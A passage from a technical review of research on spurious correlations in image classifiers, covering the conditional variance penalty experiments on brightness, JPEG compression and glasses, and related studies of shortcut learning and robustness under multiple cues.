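Some of the benefit might be unrelated to brightness. In another experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained the network on 321 unedited photographs of ten people and tested it on unedited photographs of others. The penalty lowered the error from 24.8% to 16.9%, although nobody had introduced a cue. With so few people, chance associations are common. For example, the people with glasses might happen to have darker backgrounds. The penalty discourages the network from using any feature that varies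 among photographs of the same person.

However, a general improvement of this kind should also lower the error on the aligned set. That error instead rises from 4% to 6% in the brightness experiment, and from 2% to 7% or 13% in the JPEG experiments. This increase is expected when a classifier stops relying on a cue that was helpful under training conditions.

The penalty lowers the total error only if the relation between cue and label reverses often enough in use. Suppose a fraction p of the photographs resembles the flipped set and the rest resembles the aligned set. In the brightness experiment, the penalty raises the error rate by 2 percentage points on the aligned photographs and lowers it by 12 on the flipped ones, so it reduces the total error if 12p is greater than 2(1 − p), or if p is above 14%. In the JPEG experiment, the threshold is 23% for the unknown intervention and 9% for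 the known one. Below these thresholds, the classifier from pooled training makes fewer mistakes, even though it relies on the cue.

The error rates also depend on the weight chosen for the penalty. A heavier penalty should lead to fewer mistakes when the cue changes but more when nothing changes, so each pair of error rates reflects one of several possible trade-offs between the two.

### Other strengths, groupings and test sets

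Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the brightness experiment for β = 5, 10 and 20 and for 200, 2,000 and 5,000 groups. For each of these nine combinations, they tried three kinds of groups, using copies of one photograph, different photographs of one person, or photographs of different people. They trained networks with two methods and tested every network on all four test sets. They show the resulting 216 average error rates in charts without printing the exact values.

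The paper reports that grouping copies of the same photograph works best, followed by grouping different photographs of the same person. When the groups mix different people, the penalised network performs much more like the pooled one. This suggests that the advantage comes mainly from knowing which photographs belong together, since a general pressure towards similar outputs would have worked about as well with different people in the groups.

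The text doesn't give error rates for β = 5 or β = 10, so we can't tell from it precisely how quickly the flipped error grows with β.

According to the paper, at β = 20 and c = 2,000 the pooled network performs badly on the all-brightened set as well as on the flipped set. The main results table gives an upper bound on the all-brightened error. If the classes are equally large, an aligned error of 4% means the network misses at most 8% of the brightened people with glasses, and a flipped error of 37% means it detects glasses on at most 74% of the brightened bare faces. The all-brightened error is therefore at most 41%. It would be about 20% if both classes contributed equally to the errors, and higher if the network mostly mistakes bright bare faces for faces with glasses.

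For JPEG quality, the average error on the unmodified and fully compressed sets must match the average on the aligned and flipped sets, apart from chance variation. This average is about 34% for pooled training, 21% for the penalty with an unknown intervention, and 10% for the penalty with a known one. The pooled network must therefore have an error rate of about 34% or more on at least one of the unmodified and fully compressed sets, even though image quality no longer differs between the classes in either.

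The groupings ranked in the same order in the JPEG experiment. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also report that the pooled network performed very differently at mean qualities of 40 and 50, and suggest that quality may no longer predict the label well enough at 50.

Detectability may be the better explanation. At a mean of 50, compression still separates the two classes in the training data, but its traces are fainter, and a small network given such small images may not detect them. If so, whether the network relies on a cue depends on how easily it can detect the cue as well as how closely the cue follows the label.

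### How many grouped images are enough?

The linear version of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's theory requires at least as many groups as there are independent directions in which the style features vary. Each pair of images rules out one direction, because the network must give both images the same output. If only brightness varied, one pair would be enough. Photographs of the same person also differ in pose, expression and background, so an unknown intervention needs more pairs than a known one.

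Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that small group counts make training in batches harder, because the penalty has no effect in a batch without groups. They keep the members of a group together when they shuffle the data. A pass through 20,000 photographs takes about 167 batches of 120, so a group count of 200 leaves an average of 1.2 grouped images per batch. The table shows how often a batch would contain no group, assuming that all groups are pairs and are placed randomly in the data.

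| Task | Training images | Group count | Pairs per batch | Batches without a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 20,000 | 200 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Faces | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12 | almost none |
| Stick figures | 20,000 | 20 | 0.12 | 89% |
| Stick figures | 20,000 | 50 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Rotated digits | 10,200 | 200 | 2.4 | 10% |

The stick-figure experiment uses computer-generated drawings of adults and children. The core feature is height, and the spurious attribute is movement. In the training data, children move their arms and legs a lot and adults stand almost still, as might happen if most photographs of children came from a playground. The pooled network misclassifies 3% of a test set with the same pattern and 41% of a test set in which adults move a lot. With the penalty, using only 50 pairs of images that show the same person in slightly different postures, the error rate is 4% on the first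 test set and 9% on the second.

The penalised network's error varies widely between runs with 20 pairs, but stays about the same from 50 to 2,000 pairs. The penalty can therefore work even if three-quarters of the batches contain no pair, since training passes through the data many times. More pairs would not help the pooled network, because they would also show mostly lively children and motionless adults.

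It is somewhat unclear what the 41% error rate measures. The main text describes the second test set as a reversal of the training pattern, but according to the appendix, both children and adults make large movements in it. If the appendix is right, this set corresponds to the all-brightened set, in which the cue is misleading for only one class. In that case, if the two classes are the same size and the network still misclassifies about 3% of the children, it must misclassify roughly 79% of the adults.

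The rotated-digit experiment uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, plus a few copies that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen rotated by 35 to 70 degrees. With 10,000 originals and 200 rotated copies, the error on rotated test digits is 22% with pooled training. Using the penalty to link each copy with its original lowers the error to 10%. An earlier version of the paper used 100 copies and reported a fall from 33% to 16%. The penalty with 100 copies therefore did better than pooled training with 200, although the settings may have differed between versions.

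Rotation is not correlated with any particular digit here, so the 22% does not measure reliance on a spurious cue. It shows that the network has seen too few rotated digits to recognise them reliably. Additional copies help pooled training in this task because they give the network more of the rotated examples it needs, whereas in the JPEG experiment they repeat the misleading association.

### Which people are in the groups

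In the gender experiment, the label is whether a celebrity is a man or a woman, and glasses are now the spurious attribute. Most men in the 16,982 training photographs wear glasses, and most women do not. The aligned set has the same pattern. In the flipped set, all the women wear glasses and none of the men do.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen kept the group count at 500 and varied the share of men among the grouped photographs. The overall numbers of men and women in the training data stayed equal.

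| Men among grouped images | Pooled, aligned | Pooled, flipped | Penalty, aligned | Penalty, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 38.5% | 5.9% | 24.1% |
| 75% | 2.0% | 43.4% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 47.6% | 7.7% | 30.6% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 49.0% | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 50.1% | 10.5% | 32.9% |
| 100% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 10.1% | 35.7% |

The penalty lowers the flipped error in every row, but balanced groups give the best result on both test sets. If the groups contain only men, the network can learn directly that glasses don't change a man's gender, but it must generalize this to women. It partly does, since the flipped error is still 14 points lower than with pooled training.

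Pooled training ignores the groups, yet its flipped error also rises, from 38.5% to 49.4%, probably because the grouped photographs include combinations that are otherwise rare. A group of photographs of one woman may show her both with and without glasses, and the picture with glasses is a counterexample to the general pattern. If all the groups consist of men, the training data lose most of these pictures. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also note that because glasses are either present or absent, adding groups works like ordinary data augmentation, and the penalty's advantage over pooled training shrinks as the number of groups grows.

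Adding training images without adding counterexamples doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the experiment, the pooled network did worse on the flipped set as the total number of training images increased, apparently because it relied more on the glasses.

These error rates are weaker evidence about the effect of a single attribute than those from the brightness experiment. The aligned and flipped sets show different people, not the same faces with glasses added or removed, so they may also differ in age, clothing or background. The flipped set is also smaller, with 1,120 photographs, so its 38.5% error rate has a margin of about 2.9 percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain the difference between 30.6% and 29.6% in the table, but not the difference between 24.1% and 38.5%.

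Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested whether the small network relies on glasses only because it cannot extract anything better from a face. They used Inception V3, a much larger network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. They kept its internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict gender. With balanced groups, the error on the flipped set was 30.3% without the penalty and 21.7% with it. Better features help both methods, but the large network without the penalty still makes more mistakes on the flipped set than the small network with the penalty.

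## How the strength of a cue changes reliance on it in other experiments

A cue's strength can mean its size, which is how much it changes the image, or its reliability, which is the share of training images in which it indicates the correct label. A test can also be severe because its images differ greatly from the training data, but the size of this shift is a property of the test, not of the classifier.

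In the brightness experiment, β sets the size of the brightness change, and the label always determines its direction. Natural variation in brightness partly hides this link, so a larger β also makes the visible cue more reliable. In the worked example with two measurements, a rule based on brightness alone would be right for 69% of the training photographs at d = 0.5, 84% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 2. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also raise β in the test photographs, so the shift grows too.

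Reliance on a cue can also depend on the share of training images that carry it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this share as a separate factor from the strength of the cue in those images. In the brightness experiment, every training image carries the cue.

### Easy cues against reliable ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used artificial data to separate how easy a feature is to pick up from how reliably it predicts the label. Each example had two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious cue. Each number was y·μ plus standard normal noise, where y is the label, +1 or −1. The number's sign matched the label with probability Φ(μ), which they call the feature's predictivity. They multiplied each number by a factor α and spread it over 100 input values along a random direction.

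A larger α makes a feature more "available", or easier for a network to extract, without making it more informative, because α magnifies the noise as much as the signal. Raising α is like recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres. In these terms, β mostly raises μ, because it moves the two classes apart while the natural variation in brightness stays the same.

The core feature had a predictivity of 90%. When the cue was equally predictive but had a larger α, the networks relied on it more than on the core feature. With a large enough α, they did so even when the cue was less predictive. The best possible classifier also makes some use of the cue, so Hermann and colleagues counted only the networks' reliance in excess of that. The excess grew with the depth of the network. It was small in linear networks and larger in networks with nonlinear units.

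In their theory of very wide two-layer networks, a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. If the core feature has 90% predictivity, a cue with 85% would need only about 1.24 times the core feature's α for the network to become more sensitive to the cue. A cue with 70% would need 2.4 times as much, and one with 60% about five times. The proof relies on several approximations and does not give the size of the preference, so these thresholds are rough.

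Experiments with images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image, used each shape's colour to encode one of the two numbers, and varied the shapes' sizes. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on test images with matching backgrounds and fell on those with mismatched ones. Both changes were larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. Removing the background's colour, deleting patches of the background or enlarging the bird improved accuracy on the mismatched images.

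A brightness change affects far more of a portrait than glasses do, so a network could rely on brightness more than the cue's reliability alone would justify.

In a trained network, however, availability may depend partly on reliability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a spurious label and the true label, and found that the spurious label was more available when the correlation was higher.

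### Different cues with the same reliability

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several cues under the same strict conditions. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on 800 images per dataset. In one dataset, the label is whether a celebrity is smiling, and every photograph has a watermark in the lower right corner. The watermark's opacity varies continuously from invisible to solid. The opacity falls in one half of that range for 98% of the smiling photographs and in the other half for 98% of the rest.

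That leaves only eight training images in each of the two rare groups, such as smiling people with the watermark that usually goes with a neutral face. A second version of each dataset weakens the link between cue and class by giving one class equal numbers of images with each kind of cue, while the other class keeps the 98% to 2% split. Classifying by the cue alone would be right for 98% of the training images in the first version and 74% in the second.

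The table shows accuracy on test images, averaged over the four combinations of label and cue, with accuracy in the worst combination in brackets.

| Label | Cue | 98% link in both classes | 98% link in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 51% (2%) | 68% (12%) |
| Smiling | watermark opacity | 51% (7%) | 59% (1%) |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | colour cast from the hospital | 55% (9%) | 75% (42%) |
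| Blond hair | gender | 73% (38%) | 76% (41%) |

A classifier that followed only the cue would average 50% accuracy over the four groups. With the strong link, the classifiers trained with background brightness and watermark opacity as cues score very close to that. This average equals the mean of the aligned and flipped accuracies, so if aligned accuracy is at least 95%, both classifiers are wrong on more than 90% of the images whose cue points to the wrong class. The pooled network in the brightness experiment was wrong on 37% of such images, but it had 25 times as many training images, and many of its test photographs had barely changed in brightness.

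Gender is as reliable a cue as the watermark but harms performance much less. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the complexity of gender, which a network has to recognise by combining hair, jaw, make-up and other details. Their explanation is plausible, but the label also changes from row to row, and blond hair is probably easier to detect than a smile. A cleaner comparison would keep the label the same and change only the cue.

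Weakening the link raises the average in every row, partly because there is then one rare group instead of two. For the watermark, however, accuracy in the worst group falls from 7% to 1%. A less reliable cue can therefore still mislead a network almost completely on the one combination that was rare in training.

These averages split the watermarks into only two groups, below and above 50% opacity, so they do not show how errors change as a watermark gradually becomes more opaque. The square images come closer, because Delzer and Bender tested the classifier on a grid of foreground and background brightness levels. In the version with the strong link, the classifier's answer switched at nearly the same background level however bright the square was. A gradual change in a cue can thus abruptly change the answer for a single image. The error rate over many photographs can still rise gradually,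 because different photographs may switch at different points.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, added a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise to simple pictures of shapes. They first varied each artifact's intensity to see how it affected a network's reliance on the artifact, then trained networks to rely on the artifact as much as possible. Their main experiment therefore compares kinds of artifact rather than intensities.

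It tests whether one can recognise such networks from explanations of their answers, such as heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an answer most. For each artifact, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained another classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations. On one set of pictures, the classifier using heatmaps was right 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing. On another set, it was right at least 98% of the time for all three.

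The noise covers the entire picture, as a brightness change does, and it was the hardest artifact to trace in the first set. A classifier can therefore rely strongly on a cue even when that reliance is hard to find in a heatmap. Brightness-shifted test sets avoid this problem because they do not require locating the cue.

### A model with separability and correlation as separate parameters

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a model that extends the earlier worked example to cues that sometimes point to the wrong label. Each feature forms two normally distributed clusters. The separability m measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. For a single measurement whose clusters have means +d and −d and standard deviation 1, m = d². The correlation severity ζ is the share of training images in which the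 cue agrees with the label.

If m₁ is the separability of the core feature and m₂ that of the cue, the most accurate linear classifier computes a score in which the core feature contributes m₁ on average and the cue contributes τm₂, towards the right label or the wrong one. The relative weight τ satisfies

τ = tanh(½·ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + τ²m₂)).

The logarithm grows with the correlation and pushes the weight up. The fraction pushes it down, because a well-separated cue needs less weight to have the same effect on the score. When the cue points to the wrong label, the chance of a mistake is

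Φ(−(m₁ − τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂)).

Solving these equations for m₁ = 1 gives the following error rates on such images. A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify 15.9% of them.

| Cue agrees with label in training | m₂ = 1 | m₂ = 4 | m₂ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| 90% | 36% | 52% | 54% |
| 98% | 47% | 87% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 91% | almost 100% |

The last row is the earlier worked example, where reliance keeps growing as the cue becomes easier to separate. In the first row, by contrast, the cue is right only 60% of the time, and making it sixteen times as separable raises the error by only two percentage points. A classifier that followed this cue closely would be wrong on most of the other 40% of the training images, so the best classifier relies on the cue only slightly, however clear it is.

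The brightness experiment is closest to the last row, so its errors may overstate what would happen with ordinary photographs. Some people wear glasses indoors and many go without them outdoors, so real collections would contain counterexamples. According to the model, even a few of these limit the effect of a very clear cue.

However, the model describes the best linear classifier, whereas the experiments with shapes and birds show that deep networks can rely on an easy cue more than they should. The watermark results suggest the same. The model also assumes that the classifier has access to the true proportions, but a large network can memorise eight exceptions without learning anything general from them.

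*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives another way to see why exceptions matter. If digits and colours have a correlation of r, the digits leave a share of 1 − r² of the variation in colour unexplained. For two equally common colours that match the label in 98% of images, r is 0.96 and this share is 8%. At 90% agreement it is 36%. At 100% it is zero, so the effect of colour cannot be separated from that of the digit using the training data.

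Wang and colleagues built their model to study adversarial training, which adds small changes to the training images that push the classifier towards a wrong answer. They predict that a common form, which limits the change to each input value separately, reduces reliance on moderately correlated cues over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is severe, they predict this benefit only if the core feature is easier to separate than the cue. They confirmed these predictions on artificial data with linear classifiers.

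### Coloured digits and the size of the shift

In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) varied the shift but kept the training conditions fixed. The task was to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). In training, 98% of the low digits were green and 98% of the high digits were red. Six test sets followed the same colour rule for 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the images. Over 100 repetitions with new colourings, ordinary networks became less accurate with each increase in the shift.

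This decline does not mean that reliance increased, because each network took all six tests without any further training. If A is its accuracy on images with the usual colour and F its accuracy on images with the unusual one, its accuracy on a test set with a share p of usual colours is

p·A + (1 − p)·F.

Accuracy is a straight line in p, apart from chance differences between the images. For example, if A is 99% and F is 60%, accuracy is 98% at p = 0.98, about 80% at p = 0.5 and 64% at p = 0.1. The slope, A − F, measures how much the network depends on colour, and two test sets are enough to find it.

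Error is not linear in the size of each change; in the earlier worked example, the flipped error follows an S-shaped curve as the test strength rises. A graph of error against shift is therefore easier to interpret when the shift is a change in proportions than when it is a change in size.

Chaibub Neto also balanced the training data, so that each colour was equally common in both classes. Accuracy still fell under larger shifts, though less than before. His balancing method may explain part of the remaining fall. Each unusual combination of colour and class had only 600 original images, and he added 24 randomly rotated copies of each to reach 15,000. Among the unrotated images, colour still matched the label in 15,000 of every 15,600 cases, or 96%. A network that could detect rotation could therefore still use colour to classify digits without added rotation, such as those in the test set.

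### A comparison with text

Experiments from 2026 with text classifiers compare many cues while holding reliability at 100%. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on sets of passages in which two attributes always went together. In one set, for example, all the code contained Spanish text and all the prose was in English. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

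They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 attributes and gave each attribute a single strength score. The difference between two scores correctly predicted which attribute the model would follow in 92% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Both attributes in a pair matched the training labels perfectly, so a difference in reliability cannot explain why the model followed one over the other.

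The researchers also made the losing attribute more intense, for instance by turning every sentence of a passage into a blatant lie. On average, this multiplied the odds in favour of that attribute by about 40. When the two attributes were nearly equal in strength, the winner changed in 58% of cases. When one was clearly stronger, the winner hardly ever changed, because the odds in its favour were more than 20,000 to 1.

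### Does reliance grow smoothly or jump?

The results suggest that reliance on a cue rises steeply over a narrow range of cue strength and more slowly elsewhere. In the Gaussian model with 98% agreement, for example, increasing the cue's separability from 1 to 4 raises the error on mismatched images from 47% to 87%, but increasing it further to 16 adds only three percentage points.

The best weight can jump while the error changes little. For m₂ = 16, τ jumps from about 0.25 to about 0.8 when the agreement passes roughly 98.9%, because two very different weights give almost the same training accuracy at that point. The error on mismatched images rises only from 98% to nearly 100%.

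Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found a difference between pooled training at mean JPEG qualities of 40 and 50 that may be an example of a sudden change in a real network. The compression itself changes gradually. The standard JPEG software rounds image detail to steps that are 25% finer at quality 40 than at 30, and 20% finer at 50 than at 40.

The distributions for the two sets of compressed photographs also overlap, sharing about 62% of their area when the standard deviation is 10. If half the flipped test photographs are compressed, the flipped error of any single network can differ by at most about 19 percentage points between the two means. A larger difference would have to come from what the networks learned during training.

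Even so, three mean qualities are too few to distinguish a true jump from a steep curve. The average over five training runs could also hide differences between runs. If three networks relied heavily on image quality and two did not rely on it at all, the average would look like moderate reliance. Something similar happened with the text classifiers, where retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of two nearly equal attributes the model relied on. Training networks at every quality from 40 to 50 and reporting each run's error separately would show whether JPEG quality behaves the same way.

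## Classifiers protected against one change and tested on another

Training with the conditional variance penalty protects a classifier against the changes that occur within its training groups, but the photographs it is later used on may differ in other ways. A photograph may have heavy JPEG compression when the images within each group differed only in brightness, or it may show an unseen intervention, a kind of change that occurred in no training image.

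### What the penalty leaves alone

The proof behind Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's linear theorem shows how far the protection reaches. In their linear model, an image is a list of pixel values x, the sum of a part that depends on the core features and a part W·s. Here s lists the style features, and each column of the matrix W is the pattern of pixel changes that one style feature produces. The classifier multiplies x by a list of weights θ to get a score. Two images in one group share their core features, so they differ only by W(s − s′). With an infinitely strong penalty, training can choose only weights that give both images the same score:

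θᵗW(s − s′) = 0.

Suppose there are two style features, brightness and compression, with pixel patterns w₁ and w₂. If every group consists of a photograph and a brighter copy, the difference between the two images is always a multiple of w₁. The condition becomes θᵗw₁ = 0, so the classifier gives brightness no weight. But the condition does not restrict θᵗw₂, which is determined by the ordinary training loss, so the classifier still gives compression weight if it is correlated with glasses in the training data. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all style features vary within the groups.

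Suppose we add compression to the earlier worked example, so that each of three measurements (core, brightness and compression) equals y plus independent standard normal noise. Ordinary training gives them equal weights. Training with brightness pairs removes the weight on brightness and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Cue that points to the wrong label | Error, ordinary training | Error, protected against brightness |
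|---|---|---|
| neither | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| brightness | 28% | 7.9% |
| compression | 28% | 50% |
| both | 72% | 50% |

The protection against brightness changes works as intended, but the error on photographs with misleading compression rises from 28% to 50%, even though the weight on compression has not changed. In those photographs, brightness still matched the correct label, and before the protection it helped the glasses outweigh the compression.

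The weight on compression can also grow. Suppose that brightness and compression have a correlation of 0.5 among photographs of people with the same label. The two cues then carry some of the same information, so ordinary training gives each of them two-thirds as much weight as the core feature. Once brightness has no weight, the best weight for compression rises to match the core feature's.

### Why grey elephants helped with red-brown ones

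In one of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiments, protection did carry over to a new change. The classifier had to tell horses from elephants in 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They added greyscale copies of 250 elephant photographs to the training data, bringing the total to 1,850 images, and grouped each copy with its original. One test set kept all the original colours. In another, they turned the horses grey and shifted the elephants' hue by about a tenth of the colour wheel, which made grey skin red-brown. No training image had a shifted hue.

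| Training | Error, original colours | Error, changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 24% | 52% |
| Penalty | 30% | 30% |

(The figure's caption gives 53% instead of 52%.) Like the compressed copies of faces, the greyscale copies could not help pooled training, because they only added more grey elephants to the training set. With the penalty, the error was the same whether or not the colours changed. Each test set has only 414 images, so an error rate of 30% has a margin of about 4.4 points either way. The 22-point improvement is far larger than that, but the six-point rise in error on the original colours is less certain.

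ImageMagick describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and lightness. Making a greyscale copy sets the saturation to zero, and the change in the test set shifts the hue, but both keep the lightness. A photograph recoloured to show a red-brown elephant therefore has the same greyscale version as the original. If a network gives every photograph the same output as its greyscale version, it must also give these two photographs the same output, even though its training data contained no red-brown elephants.

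This works because removing all colour is a more drastic change than shifting it. Pairs with a shifted hue would give a weaker guarantee for grey images, since repeated hue shifts never produce a grey image. Brightness and compression have no such relation, because no amount of brightening turns a compressed photograph into an uncompressed one.

The argument assumes that the network treats all photographs this way, but the pairs contained only elephants. The network also had to extend what it learned to horses, much as protection partly extended from men to women in the gender experiment. The test set combines a familiar edit of horses with a new edit of elephants, so the 30% error rate averages over both difficulties. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also made a test set with a shifted hue for both animals, which isolates the new edit better, but they show its error rates only in a chart.

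### Colour jitter and unusual poses

Developers more often protect a classifier by data augmentation, which randomly alters training images but keeps their labels. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) looked for side effects of augmentation. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour and darker lighting, set it apart. The researchers used only the most important factor for each photograph in their analysis.

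Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 many times with different amounts of colour jitter, which randomly alters brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For each factor they calculated an error ratio, the error rate on photographs with that factor divided by the error rate on all photographs. Stronger jitter lowered the ratio for unusual colours and dark lighting, as expected. But it raised the ratio for unusual poses, and they conclude that colour jitter hurts robustness to pose. Blurring the training images also raised the ratio for pose but lowered it for texture.

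The use of error ratios weakens this conclusion. Each photograph has one main factor, so the average of the ratios, weighted by how common each factor is, always equals 1. If the ratio for colour falls, at least one other ratio must rise. For example, suppose a network misclassifies 16% of the photographs with unusual poses and 20% of all photographs, a ratio of 0.80. If jitter corrects only mistakes about colour and the overall error falls to 19.5%, the ratio for pose rises to 0.82 with no new mistakes. The ratios for pose in the experiment are also close to 0.8 and vary by only a few hundredths. They show that jitter helps less with pose than with colour, but showing harm would require error rates for each factor.

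Augmenting training data with obvious changes does not stop a classifier from relying on subtler cues either. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that developers train networks such as Inception V3 to ignore many explicitly chosen changes, yet a classifier built on Inception V3's features still relied heavily on glasses to predict gender.

### Removing one of two cues

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how training that protects a classifier against one cue affects its reliance on a second. Each image showed a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, as when an urban car stood in an alley next to a fire hydrant. The two cues varied independently, so both pointed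 to the wrong label in only 0.25% of the images.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that use labels for the cues. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. The error rates in the table are calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Training | Cue labels used | Usual mixture | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
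|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 2.4% | 17.7% | 13.6% | 71.6% |
| Group DRO | background | 4.0% | 8.2% | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 4.3% | 35.7% | 4.8% | 59.2% |
| Group DRO | both | 8.4% | 19.3% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Subsampling | background | 7.4% | 6.1% | 43.8% | 43.2% |
| Subsampling | object | 6.9% | 67.1% | 4.4% | 69.3% |

When Group DRO used only the background labels, the error on images with a misleading background fell by more than half, but the error on images with a misleading object more than doubled. Using only the object labels had the opposite effect. Subsampling had an even stronger effect, though part of this may be due to having less data, since balancing one cue leaves only about a tenth of the training images.

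Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole and conclude that protecting a classifier against one cue amplifies its reliance on the other. The pattern shows that the protection did not transfer, but not that the second cue gained weight. In the example with brightness and compression, the weight on compression stayed the same, yet the error also rose steeply on images with misleading compression and fell on images where both cues misled.

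Li and colleagues' results for ordinary ImageNet photographs are less clear. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark with Chinese characters, and ResNet-50 uses it to recognise cartons. When they added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained its last layer with augmentations aimed at particular cues. Adding random watermarks in training reduced the accuracy drop from watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 percentage points, but the measure of background reliance hardly changed, from 5.2 to 5.3. Changing the texture of the training images left the drop from watermarks at 25.9 points.

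After the change of texture, a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which Li and colleagues also count as amplification. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the difference is three photographs. The ImageNet results better support the conclusion that augmentation against one cue did little about the others.

### A rule for several cues

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives a rule for when protecting a classifier against one cue makes another more harmful. In the paper's model, the core feature and each cue take only two values, and each has a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of matching the label in training. The weight is ln(90/10) = 2.2 for a core feature that matches in 90% of cases, 1.4 for a brightness cue that matches in 80%, and 2.9 for a compression cue that matches in 95%. A linear classifier trained on unlimited data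 adds the weights that favor one label and subtracts those that favor the other. Protecting it against a cue means giving that cue a random value in every training image, which removes the cue from the sum.

When only compression is misleading in a photograph, the sum in favour of the right label before protection is 2.2 + 1.4 − 2.9 = 0.7, so the classifier is correct. Protection against brightness removes the 1.4, which leaves 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong. When both cues mislead, protection raises the sum from −2.1 to −0.7, so the classifier is still wrong. In general, protection against one more cue never lowers accuracy in the worst group, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. The classifier needs no protection against the remaining cues if the core feature outweighs them all together, because they cannot then change the answer.

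Alavi tested the rule on photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. With ordinary training, a small network had 0% accuracy when all four cues pointed to the wrong label. With protection against all four, its accuracy in the worst group was 71%. Adding protection against a cue that pointed to the right label lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points when another, unprotected cue pointed to the wrong label. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

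A further experiment used eight cues and protected the network against four of them. On images where the only misleading cues were among the other four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. It fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups of images and rose in none. The network did not learn to ignore small artificial additions to pictures in general.

The losses are much smaller when the core feature is easy to use. Alavi also trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell land birds from water birds, with the background and a watermark as spurious cues. Protecting the classifier against the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and protecting it against the watermark lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Protecting it against both raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%.

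A small brightness-protected network trained from scratch, like the one in the face experiment, resembles the cat-and-dog classifiers more than the bird classifiers. One could test it on the same photographs at each combination of two brightness levels and two compression levels.

### Training on images from the web

Many current image models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, so it is hard to find a change they have not seen. ImageNet-C, with its blur, noise and brightness corruptions, used to provide such changes. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with similar flaws. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have seen most of its corruptions before. Deliberate augmentation had a similar problem. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), cited in *LAION-C*, reported that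 augmentations that seemed to make networks more robust in general worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

LAION-C replaces these corruptions with six artificial ones that should be rare even on the web. One divides a photograph into a grid and makes alternate squares brighter or darker. The others break the picture into tiles or lines, shift parts of it, or cover it with shapes or stickers. Each corruption has five levels of intensity, and the classifier must choose one of 16 broad classes, such as bird or boat. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

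To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, the researchers trained one large model further on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. The table gives its error rates before and after this training, averaged over the intensity levels.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Brightness chessboard | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Shifted, glitchy segments | 30.2% | 3.2% |
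| Geometric shapes | 35.6% | 10.2% |
| Vertical lines | 48.8% | 6.4% |
| Mosaic tiles | 54.8% | 19.4% |
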